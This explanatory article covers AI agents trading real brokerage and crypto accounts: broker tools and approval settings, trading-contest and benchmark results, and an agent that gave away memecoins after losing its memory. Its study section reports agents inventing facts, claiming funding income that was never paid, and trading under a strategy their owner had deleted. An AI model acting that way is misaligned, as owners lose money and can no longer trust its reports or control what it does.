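# Letting AI agents trade real money: autonomous control of brokerage accounts, its risks, safeguards and regulation

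## How an AI agent comes to place orders in a real account

A trading agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, connected to tools that let it read market and account data and place orders. Banks and trading firms have let computers trade for decades. In mid-2025 hardly any broker sold such an agent to the public, but in 2026 the practice spread to ordinary customers of retail brokers. They can now give a general-purpose model instructions in plain English and let it trade with their money, at some brokers without approving each trade. *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* (Chmiel, 2026), a summary of a study by the trade publication Finance Magnates, reports that at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected agents to live client accounts between January and June 2026.

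### Accounts, orders and borrowed money

A brokerage account holds a customer's cash and investments at a broker, a firm that buys and sells on the customer's behalf. An order is the customer's instruction to the broker to buy or sell a certain amount of a stock on specific terms. A market order trades at whatever price is available at that moment. A limit order sets the worst price the customer will accept, so it may never go through. The trade happens when someone takes the other side of the order, which traders call a fill.

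A customer who buys ordinary shares with cash can lose at most the whole deposit, but a customer who borrows to buy them can lose more. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the owner's money behind it, so a customer who puts up $1,000, borrows another $1,000 and buys $2,000 of stock has leverage of 2. If the stock falls 10%, the customer loses 20%. If it falls by half, the customer's own money is gone and the broker forces the position closed, which is called a liquidation. Some cryptocurrency exchanges allow far higher leverage, so a fall of a few percent can be enough to cause a liquidation.

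A short sale is a bet that a price will fall. The customer borrows a share, sells it for, say, $50, and hopes to buy it back later for less. The customer gains $10 if the price falls to $40 but loses $70 if it rises to $120. The potential loss is unlimited because the price can keep rising.

An option is a contract that gives its buyer the right to buy or sell a stock at a fixed price up to a fixed date. Suppose a stock trades at $50 and a customer pays $2 for the right to buy it at $50 next month. If the stock is at $55 when the contract expires, the right is worth $5, and the customer has made a 150% profit on a 10% rise in the stock. If the stock is at $50 or below, the customer loses the entire $2. The seller keeps the $2 in either case but can take a very large loss.

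Brokers first limited AI agents to less risky trades, then allowed riskier ones. Robinhood, the American app-based broker that has gone furthest with agent trading, initially let agents place only "long" stock orders, meaning they could buy shares and later sell them. The Information reported that by July Robinhood had added options and planned to add cryptocurrency.

### One turn of a trading agent

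Most of these products use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. The broker runs a server that offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it needs. The customer's AI software gives the model this list along with the customer's instruction. The model can act on the account only by writing a request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The software passes the request to the broker and returns the broker's answer to the model as text. A broker needs to build such a server only once to accept whichever model a customer prefers, which Chmiel thinks helps explain how so many products launched within half a year.

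To let an agent trade at Robinhood, a customer adds the broker's MCP address to an AI application such as Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or the programming tool Cursor, logs in, and opens a separately funded brokerage account called an agentic account. According to Robinhood's help page *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can place orders only in that account, but it can see every account the customer has with the firm, including account numbers, balances, positions and order history.

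One of the broker's sample instructions is to buy $100 of a certain stock each time its price drops 2% or more in a day. Robinhood's help page *Trading with your agent* lists the ten tools available early on, and a single purchase might use six of them.

1. The model calls `get_portfolio` and learns how much cash the account has available for buying.
2. It calls `get_equity_quotes`, which returns the current price and the previous day's close for up to 20 stocks. Say the stock closed at $40.00 and now trades at $39.00. That is a fall of 2.5%, so the condition holds.
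3. At $39.00, $100 buys about 2.56 shares. The model calls `get_equity_tradability` to find out whether the broker sells fractions of this stock.
4. It calls `review_equity_order`, which simulates the order and returns any warnings.
5. If the customer has asked to approve trades, the model now shows the order and waits. Otherwise it goes straight to `place_equity_order`.
6. The broker checks the order, for instance that the account has the money, and sends it to a trading firm or an exchange, where it fills. The model can confirm this with `get_equity_orders`.

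The customer then gets a phone notification, and the trade appears in the app's activity feed. Robinhood (2026) promised both when it launched the service, along with a button that disconnects the agent. If the agent trades without asking for approval, the customer first learns of each trade from the notification.

The simulation in step 4 is a separate tool. Robinhood said at launch that agents would preview orders "when appropriate", which does not guarantee a preview before every order. The broker's checks cover the order itself, such as whether there is enough money and whether the stock can trade. If the model misreads the instruction and picks the wrong company, the order can still pass those checks.

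A language model does nothing until a program runs it, so an instruction that includes "each time" needs a schedule or a trigger. If customers bring an agent from elsewhere, their own software has to provide one. Robinhood plans to build this in with a feature called Loops, which will let an agent carry out standing instructions repeatedly, overnight if the customer chooses. In late October 2026, the broker still listed Loops as coming soon.

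### Who decides: three grades of authority

Finance Magnates sorted the launches into three tiers by how much the agent is allowed to do, and these tiers are a sensible way to think about the whole field.

At the lowest level, the agent can read the account and comment on it, for example by pointing out that half the money is in one industry, but it has no tool for placing orders. At the next level, the agent prepares each order, but the customer must confirm it before it is placed. At the highest level, the agent places orders without asking the customer, usually in a separate account with a set amount of money in it.

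Technically, little separates an agent that needs approval for each trade from one that trades autonomously. Steps 1 to 4 above are the same for both, and at Robinhood the difference is a setting or a sentence in the customer's instruction. The practical difference is larger, because a customer who approves each trade can catch the wrong company or the wrong number of zeros before any money moves. Approval also limits trading to the pace at which a person is willing to confirm orders. This gives customers an obvious reason to switch it off, for example if they want the agent to trade overnight while they sleep.

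None of the launches that Finance Magnates reviewed let an agent deposit, withdraw or transfer a client's money. The brokers let agents swap one asset for another within the account, so an agent can still lose money by trading badly.

### How this differs from older trading programs

Older trading algorithms follow rules that a person wrote in advance. A programmer might tell the program to buy a stock when it drops 2% in a day, and the program will do so every time until someone changes the rule. Its owner can run it on ten years of past prices and see each trade it would have made. Robo-advisors work on the same principle. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) describes how the customer answers a few questions and receives a fixed mix of funds, which the program restores from time to time.

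The same article gives an example of an instruction that no such program could follow: cut exposure if volatility rises dramatically. The customer has not said how large a rise is dramatic, over what period to measure it, which holdings to sell or how much of each, so the model decides all of this when it trades. It may decide differently on another day or if the customer words the request another way. Leaving these decisions to the model is the main attraction, since most people can say roughly what they want but cannot write a trading rule. It also means that nobody, including the customer, has seen the full rule before it takes effect.

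The distinction is less clear than this suggests. The 2% instruction is a fixed rule in plain English that any broker's software could have carried out years ago. An agent can also write its own fixed rule and then apply it. In one of Robinhood's examples, an agent tests a "mean reversion" strategy on past prices (buying stocks that have dropped unusually far and selling when they recover) and then runs it. Other examples leave nearly every decision to the model. When asked to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, it chooses the sources, the companies and the amounts.

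An open-ended goal, which has no point of completion, goes further still. The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases* goes through the broker's sample instructions and notes drily that "just make money" is not on the list yet. Customers can type it anyway, because the instruction is free text.

### From a test for enthusiasts to a mass product

Robinhood opened its service in beta, a public test version, on 27 May 2026. It accepted only connected agents, which are trading agents that customers bring from elsewhere and link to the broker's systems. This suited people who already used such software. Abhishek Fatehpuria, a vice president of product at Robinhood, told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted early adopters to "bring their own tools" and hoped to learn from them. The arrangement also saved Robinhood money, because customers or their AI providers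 paid to run the models.

Five days later Interactive Brokers, a large broker popular with experienced traders, connected Claude to its 4.75 million customer accounts on much stricter terms. Every order from an agent goes into a review tab, where the client must approve it. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, followed in June with Coinbase for Agents. In August Hong (2026) reported in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that Scalable Capital, a Munich bank with more than a million customers, had opened its platform to the major AI assistants. The bank described itself as the first in Europe to do so. Its customers must approve every trade and savings plan.

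On 29 September Robinhood (2026) announced hosted agents, which remove the technical hurdle. These are trading agents that the broker offers inside its app, running on a model from an AI company. The customer names the agent, opens an agentic account, picks a model and starts typing. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, watched a demonstration that offered two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Customers pay for what the models process, though Luna is free until the end of the year. They can also subscribe to outside data for their agents, such as unusual options activity for $30 a month or a detector of social-media chatter about stocks for $8 a month.

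Roberts wrote that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access that same week, but the company described it as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". The in-app version was live by the earnings call of 27 October. According to a Chinese-language record of the call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that customers no longer needed outside tools such as Claude Code or Codex. Connected agents remain available, and Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, shows the two options side by side.

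Brokers differ most on whether a person has to approve each trade.

| Service | Launch (2026) | Approval of each trade | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, connected agents | 27 May | Not required if the customer tells the agent to go ahead without asking | Robinhood |
| Robinhood, hosted agents | Announced 29 September | On by default; the customer can turn it off | Robinhood |
| Interactive Brokers | 1 June | Required | Chmiel |
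| Scalable Capital | August | Required | Hong |
| Public | By June | The customer approves workflows that the broker's own agent proposes | Chmiel |
| eToro | By June | Not stated; the agent gets its own funded sub-account, from $200 | Chmiel |
| Coinbase | June | Not stated; the agent works within limits the customer sets | The News International |

Public is a borderline case because approving a workflow once is a looser control than approving each order it produces, and Chmiel does not say how often the customer has to confirm. Roberts notes that Public, eToro and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents through MCP, but does not describe the approval rules. The others in the Finance Magnates count are ThinkMarkets, TradeStation, IG Australia, the platforms cTrader and TraderEvolution, and moomoo, whose tool turns plain English into orders across five markets. Nine of the ten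 launches named Claude as a supported model and five named ChatGPT, so far fewer models than brokers are involved.

It is hard to establish how much trading this adds up to. Robinhood counted more than 70,000 agentic accounts in early July and said in late September that over 150,000 customers, about half a percent of its customer base, had opened one.

Robinhood said that agents "use Robinhood's tools" almost 30 million times a day. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly that often, which is probably a misreading, since many tool calls are not trades. Of the ten tools on the early list, seven only fetch information and one runs a simulation. Only the other two, which place and cancel orders, change anything in the market. The single $100 purchase described above took six tool calls. Spread over 150,000 accounts, 30 million calls comes to about 200 per account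 per day, which an agent would reach by checking a price every two minutes while the stock market is open. The number of orders cannot be worked out from the 30 million figure, but they are likely a small part of it.

The money involved is a better guide. Tenev said on the October call that customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts, and stressed that these accounts start empty, so customers had to move all of that money in. That is around $1,700 for each of September's 150,000 accounts, or less if the number of accounts has kept growing. Robinhood held close to $400 billion for its customers, so agents controlled roughly 0.06% of it. In April, the company's robo-advisor, an older kind of product, held $1.6 billion for some 285,000 customers.

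Small sums are consistent with how the company has seen customers use the accounts. Fatehpuria told The Information in July that many were experimenting. Some appeared to use their agents mainly for research, and others had an agent compete against their own trading or another agent.

That was before hosted agents, which are meant for people who don't want to tinker. Robinhood has a reason to promote them, because it charges no commission on stocks and earns its money largely from the firms that execute its customers' orders. It could therefore earn more from an agent that trades more often than its owner would, even if each order brings in less. Its cryptocurrency revenue fell 55% in the third quarter, and PYMNTS's *Robinhood Looks Beyond Crypto to Banking and Agentic Trading* (2026) reports that much of the October call was about what might come next, including agents. Tenev said that use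 of the agents and trading by them were both accelerating, but he didn't give the number of trades.

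## Do AI agents trade well? Results with real and simulated money

The argument for giving ordinary customers trading agents starts from the fact that professional investors already use the technology. Quantitative trading firms use language models to read the news, and hedge funds use them to draft memos (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Until recently, a customer with a few thousand dollars could not get a similar tool that could also place orders. Robinhood appeals to this idea in the title of its agents' product page, "Put institutional power to work".

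An agent can also stick to a plan that its owner would abandon. People sell in a panic and bet too much when they feel sure. Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026) suggests that models may be more valuable for countering such habits than for trading alone. Brokers also already let customers use their own money to buy options, or to pick a stock because they like the name, without checking their reasons. A broker that allows this needs some further reason to forbid an agent.

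Large financial firms still want a person involved when they trade real money, according to ThinkAdvisor, although they use AI almost everywhere else. A customer who lets an agent trade without approval therefore gives AI more freedom than do most of the institutions whose tools the agent is supposed to match.

Older research has also examined how private investors fare when they trade a lot. In the best-known study, *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000), the economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean followed 66,465 households at an American discount broker from 1991 to 1996. The market returned 17.9% a year, while the average household earned 16.4% and the households that traded most earned 11.4%. The heavy traders lost the difference to trading costs, since the stocks they picked were not noticeably worse.

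Commissions made up much of those costs, and Robinhood no longer charges them on stocks. But traders still pay the spread, the small gap between a stock's buying and selling prices at any moment. If the spread is 0.1%, which is plausible for a smaller company, an agent that buys and sells the whole account's worth of stock once a day loses about 22% in a year from the spread alone. Fatigue doesn't limit how often software trades, so it matters a good deal whether agents trade too much.

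### Contests in live markets

The best-known trading contest for AI agents is Alpha Arena, run by a startup called Nof1. From 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money without human help. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that all six worked from the same prompt and saw only numerical market data. Ross's *Zero alpha* adds that they could trade six cryptocurrencies and made a decision every three minutes.

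Two of the six models made money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the final balances: $12,231 for Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, $10,489 for DeepSeek, $5,799 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $5,445 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, $4,208 for Grok and $4,126 for GPT-5. Their combined balance fell from $60,000 to about $42,300. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%, slightly above the 59% implied by ForkLog's balance. DeepSeek's profit exceeded $13,000 at one point but had fallen to $489 by the end.

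Nof1 then ran four more contests, with eight models trading American technology stocks for two weeks. Each model started each contest with $10,000. Nof1 varied the instructions. It told the models to act defensively in one contest and let them see how their rivals were doing in another, and a third involved high leverage. The models lost about a third of the money overall, and only 6 of the 32 results were profitable. Grok 4.20 had the best result, in the contest where it could see its rivals' performance. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen made 1,418 with the same prompt.

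Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told the reporters that models are good at research but bad at weighing the many things that move a stock, such as analyst ratings or sales by company insiders. He said they also mistime trades, get position sizes wrong, and trade too often. "LLMs can't really make money by themselves," he said, arguing that they need a sophisticated system around them. Nof1's business is a system that retail traders can use to build agents, so he has a commercial interest in that argument, though not in the models' losses.

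*Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong's business school, describes a longer test. Ten models each started with $100,000 and traded for six weeks from April 2026, mainly in currencies. The school did not say in its announcement whether the money was real. Returns ranged from a gain of 9.9% for Qwen to a loss of 15.1% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini each made more than 1,000 trades, while Grok made around 200. The researchers found that neither trading more nor taking more risk reliably brought more profit.

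### Why a good fortnight proves little

Qwen finished first in both the original Alpha Arena and the Hong Kong test, but two short tests may not show that it can trade well. DeepSeek finished second in one and last in the other, so a model's rank can change a lot between tests.

The Sharpe ratio compares a strategy's reward with its risk. It is the amount by which the strategy's average annual return exceeds that of a safe investment, such as short-term government debt, divided by the strategy's volatility. Volatility measures how widely the returns vary around their average. A strategy that beats the safe investment by 10 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 10%, has a Sharpe ratio of 1.

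Luck can produce the same average for a while. The longer the record, the more the good and bad luck cancel out, but the uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of time. If S is the yearly Sharpe ratio and T the number of years, the uncertainty in the average return is the volatility divided by √T. Dividing the average excess return by that uncertainty gives the t-statistic, which measures how far a record stands out from luck:

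t ≈ S × √T

Statisticians usually want a t of about 2, which a trader with no skill would reach roughly one time in 40. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 needs four years to reach it, and a strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs sixteen. Alpha Arena's first contest lasted 17 days, or about 0.047 of a year, so a model would have needed a Sharpe ratio above 9. The formula assumes that each day's result is independent of the last and that extreme days are rare. Highly leveraged cryptocurrency trading breaks the second assumption, so the required ratio is even higher in practice.

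Contest results can also mislead, because some model always comes first. The blog Flat Circle, cited by ThinkAdvisor, followed 11 such arenas. At least one model made money in every arena, but the middle-ranked model made money in only two. FT Alphaville's *Claude, make me rich* similarly argues that lasting outperformance is rare among investors in general, and that the easiest explanation for it is survivorship bias, the habit of looking only at the winners after the losers have dropped out.

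Two experiments show how much luck affects returns. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five models trade with simulated money for 30 days and ranked them by return throughout. Pairs of models swapped places between 19 and 29 times, depending on how the researchers had equipped the agents. Rankings of the same models by how well they used tools or followed rules changed far less, with zero to eight swaps. The DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents, ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart, as Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other gained $21. In another, one gained $9 and the other lost $75.

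By the same arithmetic, two weeks of losses do not prove that a model is bad at trading. The evidence of overtrading is stronger than the evidence about which model won, because trading costs reduce returns on every trade and so do not average out.

### Tests with simulated money

Running a strategy on old prices gives a longer record. This works for an ordinary trading program but not for a language model, because the model's training data covers past events. A model asked in 2026 to trade through March 2020, for example, has been trained on text about the crash. Researchers call this lookahead bias. *Profit Mirage*, a paper described in Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, measured the effect. Some strategies returned thousands of percent on historical data. In tests on the period after the model's training data ended, the best agents lost half their performance or more, and many made nothing.

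Money.ca reports that in a study of more than 100 stocks over 20 years, one AI tool earned nearly 14% a year, the highest raw return in the group, but its returns swung violently. Once the researchers adjusted for risk, two simpler methods did better than every AI tool: buying and holding steadier stocks, which returned about 7.9% a year, and ARIMA, a 55-year-old statistical forecasting method.

Newer benchmarks avoid lookahead bias by using only prices from after the models' training, so they again cover short periods. *STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models a simulated $100,000 each to trade 20 large American stocks. On each of 82 trading days between March and June 2025, a model received prices, news and a list of its holdings, requested more data on stocks it selected, and then bought, sold or held. The study compared the results with those of a portfolio that put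 equal amounts into all 20 stocks and made no further trades.

The passive portfolio gained 0.4%. The best model gained 2.5%, and 8 of the 13 beat the passive portfolio, though the paper's abstract describes most models as struggling to do so. All 13 also had a smaller drawdown (the fall from a high point to a later low) than the passive portfolio's 15.2%. This is one of the better results for agents in the literature, but it is fragile. Kimi-K2, the top-ranked model, lost 4.6% when it could choose from five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with thirty. Repeated runs of another model on the same 20 stocks typically differed from their average by 3.9 percentage points, more than the best model's lead over the passive portfolio.

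*LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) tested 21 models on live prices instead of recorded ones, so that no model could have seen the outcome. From August to October 2025, each model managed two simulated portfolios for 50 trading days. One held 15 American stocks and cash. The other held bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts on events such as a recession or a ceasefire. All 21 models made money on stocks, with gains between 1.8% and 6.3%. On Polymarket, 17 of the 21 lost money, and seven of those lost more than a third of their portfolio.

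The models could buy stocks but not bet against them, so when all of them gain, the market is probably a bigger reason than their skill. GPT-4.1 had the best stock return of the 21 models, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.64. Over 50 days, about a fifth of a year, that gives a t-statistic of roughly 1.2. If 21 unskilled traders made independent bets, the chance that at least one would reach a t-statistic of 2 is nearly 40%. GPT-4.1 lost 34% on Polymarket.

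Yu and colleagues recalculated each portfolio as though its decisions had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket the delay cost about 2%, which suggests that the agents were using some timely information rather than guessing. On stocks the effect was close to zero, and a two-day delay helped slightly. A model's rating as a general chatbot was almost unrelated to its stock returns, and models built for lengthy reasoning did no better than the rest.

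In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated account at a broker that returned 34.5% from 11 March to 28 August, against 14.4% for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The account's largest fall from a peak was 26.8%, against 6.3% for the fund, and its Sharpe ratio was lower, so it earned less per unit of risk. Most of the account's lead over the fund came in the spring, and much of it disappeared in the summer.

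Language models did not earn that return, because the account ran on the system's fallback rules for the entire period. The system is designed to have two AI analysts read company news and economic data and score what they find. A fixed program then picks the ten stocks that have risen most over the past one to three months and uses the scores to adjust the portfolio. If a model's reply is missing or unusable, a preset numerical rule (a "deterministic fallback") replaces it.

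Jia and colleagues then replayed the period with the AI analysts switched on. Three versions of the system, one without AI and two with different amounts of AI influence, returned between 55.5% and 58.7%. A version that kept 5% in cash without calling a model came close to the one in which AI set the cash level. The replays also show that simulations can overstate returns. Over the dates both covered, the original replay beat the actual account by 25.8 percentage points, partly because it assumed trades that had not been completed in the account.

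### Good forecasts, oversized bets

A trader has to decide what to buy and how much. A study Elm Wealth published in June 2026 separates these decisions unusually well. Its game shows the player the front page of the *Wall Street Journal* a day before publication, with any mention of market moves blacked out. The player then bets on or against American stocks and government bonds, and can use leverage. The game has 15 front pages, one from each year from 2008 to 2022. Elm Wealth gave 120 people with financial training money to play with. They broke even on average, and about one in six lost everything.

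Four models each played ten times, starting with an imaginary $1 million. They were told to act as a typical wealthy, middle-aged American investor with no other financial wealth. The standard version of Claude called the direction correctly 61% of the time and finished with $2.6 million on average. ChatGPT was right 54% of the time and averaged $1.5 million. Grok roughly broke even, and Gemini lost half its money. Elm Wealth judged Claude and ChatGPT to be about as good at reading the news as five senior professional traders who had played the same game.

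The models' bets were large, with the average stock bet ranging from about 7 to 12 times the player's wealth. At 12 times leverage, an 8.4% move in the wrong direction wipes out the account, and American stocks have moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000. Elm Wealth compared the bets with the Merton share, a standard rule of thumb that divides the expected Sharpe ratio by a measure of the investor's risk aversion. Even on generous assumptions, the rule allowed daily swings of 7.5% to 15%, while the models' bets produced swings of about 20% to 40%.

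Oversized bets can lose money even for a trader who is usually right. A trader who loses 50% one day and gains 50% the next has an average return of zero but only 75% of the money left. The long-run growth rate is approximately the average return minus half the square of the volatility. A stronger version of Gemini predicted the direction correctly 55% of the time but lost nearly half its money. Its daily return averaged 8.3% with a volatility of 53.3%, which gives a growth rate of 0.083 − 0.533²/2, or about −6% a day.

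Elm Wealth then told the stronger models to "read" its founders' book on how much to risk before playing.

| Model (stronger version) | Average stock bet, multiple of wealth | Average final wealth | Stock bet after the book | Final wealth after the book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 5.2 | $3.34 million | 1.7 | $1.37 million |
| ChatGPT | 6.1 | $2.76 million | 1.1 | $1.20 million |
| Gemini | 14.6 | $0.53 million | 3.3 | $1.30 million |

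The book greatly improved Gemini's poor results but eliminated most of the other two models' winnings. Elm Wealth thinks they may have overcorrected. All of the models could already explain the Kelly criterion, a formula for sizing bets, when asked about a biased coin, but they did not apply it to stocks until someone pointed them towards it.

The models may have made their forecasts partly from memory, because the front pages date from years that their training data covers. Elm Wealth told them to use only reasoning and general knowledge, and it monitored the reasoning of all but Grok for signs of cheating. A model could still vaguely remember how markets reacted to a famous piece of news without mentioning a date. The finding about bet sizes doesn't depend on whether the models remembered.

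### 3,505 accounts with real cryptocurrency

The contests involved a handful of agents each. Barton and colleagues have the largest public record, covering thousands of agents that people set up and instructed themselves. The DX Research Group built and ran the two systems behind this record, so it is reporting on its own product. The researchers conclude that builders should improve the software around the model, which suits a company that makes such software. Many of their other findings are unflattering, and they list three earlier findings that they had to retract.

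The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days from 26 February 2026. Customers put real money, in the form of the Ethereum network's currency, ether, into 3,505 "vaults", each with its own agent. The agents could trade 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies with no business behind them that people buy largely as a joke or a gamble. All the agents used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B model. About every five minutes, each agent could buy, sell or do nothing. Owners steered their agents with written instructions and five sliders for settings such as risk and trading frequency.

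At the end, 16.2% of the vaults were in profit. The median vault returned 0.492 times its owner's deposit, a loss of about half, yet owners together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. Both figures can be right if larger deposits did better than smaller ones, or if their owners withdrew them before the agents had traded much of them, but Barton and colleagues do not explain the gap.

The rules made it hard to win. Each trade cost 2.3%, a fee the designers deliberately made punishing, and the game periodically eliminated the weakest coin. An agent that moved its whole balance every time would lose about half its account to fees after 15 purchases and 15 sales, even if the coins' value didn't change. The average vault made about 86 transactions, though many probably involved only part of the balance. No comparable group of people traded under the same fee and rules, so we can't tell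 from the 16.2% figure whether humans would have done better. The figure only reflects how software that could act every five minutes performed when each trade carried a high fee.

The agents also behaved alike, and at one point 1,544 of them bought the same coin within an hour. Owners who gave concrete, numerical instructions were in profit 4.2 times as often as the median owner. Of the 87 who used only the sliders and never wrote to their agent, 41% made money. These owners may have been more careful to begin with, so the way they gave instructions may not explain the difference.

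### The second fleet: mostly simulated money, with leverage

The laboratory's second system has been running since 8 June 2026, with published records up to 15 August. Between 91 and 117 agents were active at any time. They traded on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid, using perpetuals, which are contracts that follow an asset's price, have no expiry date and allow leverage. Most accounts started with a simulated $10,000 and traded at live prices. A few customers used real money, in 5,035 fills with positions of $14 to $2,000. Barton and colleagues analyse both kinds of account together and report no separate return for real money, so the results mainly describe simulated trading.

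The study compared the agents with human traders on the same exchange who had accounts of between $1,000 and $100,000. Over one week in August, 15% of the agents were ahead, against 53% of the human accounts. Over four days, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades and the humans on 50%, although both held positions for about two hours. The human sample came from the exchange's leaderboard, which may over-represent successful traders. But the agents avoided some costs that the humans had to pay, because the simulation filled every order at the current price and never charged funding, the regular payment that holders of perpetuals make to each other.

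Fees account for only about a third of the losses. Up to late July, the agents lost a combined $217,000 at the standard fee and would have lost $148,000 with no fee. In the memecoin game, by contrast, the fee alone could have ruined an active trader.

The agents tended to buy what had just gone up. The coins they bought had typically risen 1.4% in the previous four hours and then barely moved in the next four. They also favored contracts the software showed them. Each agent saw a list of nine contracts, made up of the top three by gains, by losses and by trading volume. Nearly half of all purchases and short sales involved a contract on that list, about five times what random choice would produce. The third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, attracted 1.75 times as many trades as the fourth, which was not.

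Giving the model far more market context didn't improve its choices, and neither did adding a separate research agent. When a position rose, the agents rarely kept the gain. About 43% of positions were up by at least 3% at some point within a day, and almost half of those ended in a loss. A fixed automatic exit would have done better, but the fleet still would not have been profitable.

The agents' largest flaw was in how they sized positions, as in Elm Wealth's game. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six groups by how much the price had been moving before the trade. Prices in the most volatile group moved 5.7 times as much as in the calmest. The agents' median leverage was 5 in every group, although a careful trader would use less leverage when prices are more volatile.

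In the calmest group of contracts, the price typically moved about 0.3% in an hour, which at a leverage of 5 changes the owner's money behind the position by 1.5%. In the wildest group, the typical hourly move was about 1.75%, which changes that money by nearly 9%. The agents even made somewhat larger bets on the wilder contracts. The share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest group to 4.3% in the wildest.

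Only 205 positions, or 3.2%, ended in liquidation, but they accounted for 74% of losses before subtracting gains. The exchange keeps the money behind each position separate, so a liquidation took only that money and not the whole account. In the simulation, a position could lose about twice as much as on the real exchange before the forced sale. Barton and colleagues expect liquidations to come earlier and do more damage with real money.

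Owners' choices contributed to these results, along with the model's judgement. Leverage depended mostly on how the owner had set the risk slider, and when owners named a number in their instructions, agents generally followed it. Of the 205 liquidations, 128 came from agents that chased rising prices and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum, although these agents held only about 11% of all positions. Agents that also chased rising prices but had a lower frequency setting held 411 positions, none of which was liquidated. Asking the model to work out how close it was to liquidation before it traded did not make its positions smaller.

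To test whether a stronger model would have done better, the researchers presented 416 situations that agents had faced to Claude Fable 5 and two versions of Qwen3.7. They measured how far each choice fell short of the best result available. The three models' average shortfalls were between 263.3 and 264.4 basis points (hundredths of a percent), a difference too small to be meaningful. When the researchers removed the option of doing nothing, all three picked trades that were about as good as random ones. The models performed equally well because none of them could predict the market over these short periods.

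This is compatible with Elm Wealth's finding that stronger models got more out of the news, because Elm Wealth gave its players the next day's newspaper, while the DX agents had only information that every other trader had too. The choice of model did affect the cost of the test, which was $8.25 with the cheaper Qwen and $203.61 with Claude. It also affected consistency. When the researchers repeated the same situation, Claude changed its choice in 35% of cases, and the Qwen models did so in 90% to 95%. The changes made no measurable difference to the results, but an owner who tries an instruction once and likes the trade cannot expect the same trade next time.

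It is unclear how far these results apply to Robinhood customers, because none of the tests took place in an ordinary customer's brokerage account. An agent that buys large-company stocks with cash can't be forced into liquidation, and it pays far less than 2.3% per trade. But short-term prices are just as hard to predict, and customers gain access to leverage as brokers add options and other riskier products.

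### Invented facts, deleted instructions and a mistaken gift

Some losses come from faulty record-keeping rather than poor forecasting. A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions, so the software stores notes and feeds them back to it. If the notes are wrong or out of date, the agent trades on them anyway.

In the first DX fleet, the agents' reasoning contained invented facts in 13.3% of trades at the start and 6.1% three weeks later. When agents looked at the market and decided not to trade, the rate of invented facts stayed between 41% and 54%. In the second fleet, agents reported income from funding payments, which the simulation never made. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under a strategy that its owner had deleted, and was still citing it three weeks later. Agents that wrote more notes tended to earn slightly less. The software regularly prompted agents to condense what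 they had stored, but 40% of the time the file got longer.

A gap in an AI agent's memory proved expensive in February 2026. The programmer Nik Pash had given the agent, called Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $50,000, access to trading systems and an account on X. Strangers created a coin in the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent got into the habit of buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the coin and sending it to people who begged for money online.

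Pash describes what happened next in pashpashpash, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's session crashed because a tool call's name exceeded the AI provider's 200-character limit. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. From these it learned that it bought tokens and gave them away, but not that it already owned 52 million of them. That fact was only in the crashed session, because the agent had never written it to a file.

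A stranger then asked for 4 SOL, the Solana network's cryptocurrency, worth about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $300 worth of its coin but checked its balance only after the purchase. It mistook the whole balance of 52 million tokens for the amount it had just bought and sent it all. Pash first suspected prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that a model reads, but found no sign of an attack.

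Reports value the gift differently because the coin's price was moving. ForkLog puts it at about $250,000. Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* gives the same value at the time of the transfer and more than $420,000 later, while Pash's own figure is $450,000. The recipient got only about $40,000 for the tokens because there were too few buyers for so many at once.

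Agents at the brokers that launched them in the first half of 2026 cannot move money out of an account, so this transfer could not have happened there. But those agents could still make the underlying mistake. An agent that confused its total holding with its latest purchase, and was told to sell what it had just bought, would also sell shares that the customer meant to keep for years. The order would pass the broker's checks because the customer owns the shares.

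## False news and planted instructions

The agent Lobstar Wilde gave its tokens away because its own records were incomplete, and as far as its owner could tell, nobody had attacked it. But an outsider can deliberately cause similar mistakes without access to the account, because trading agents act on text that strangers write.

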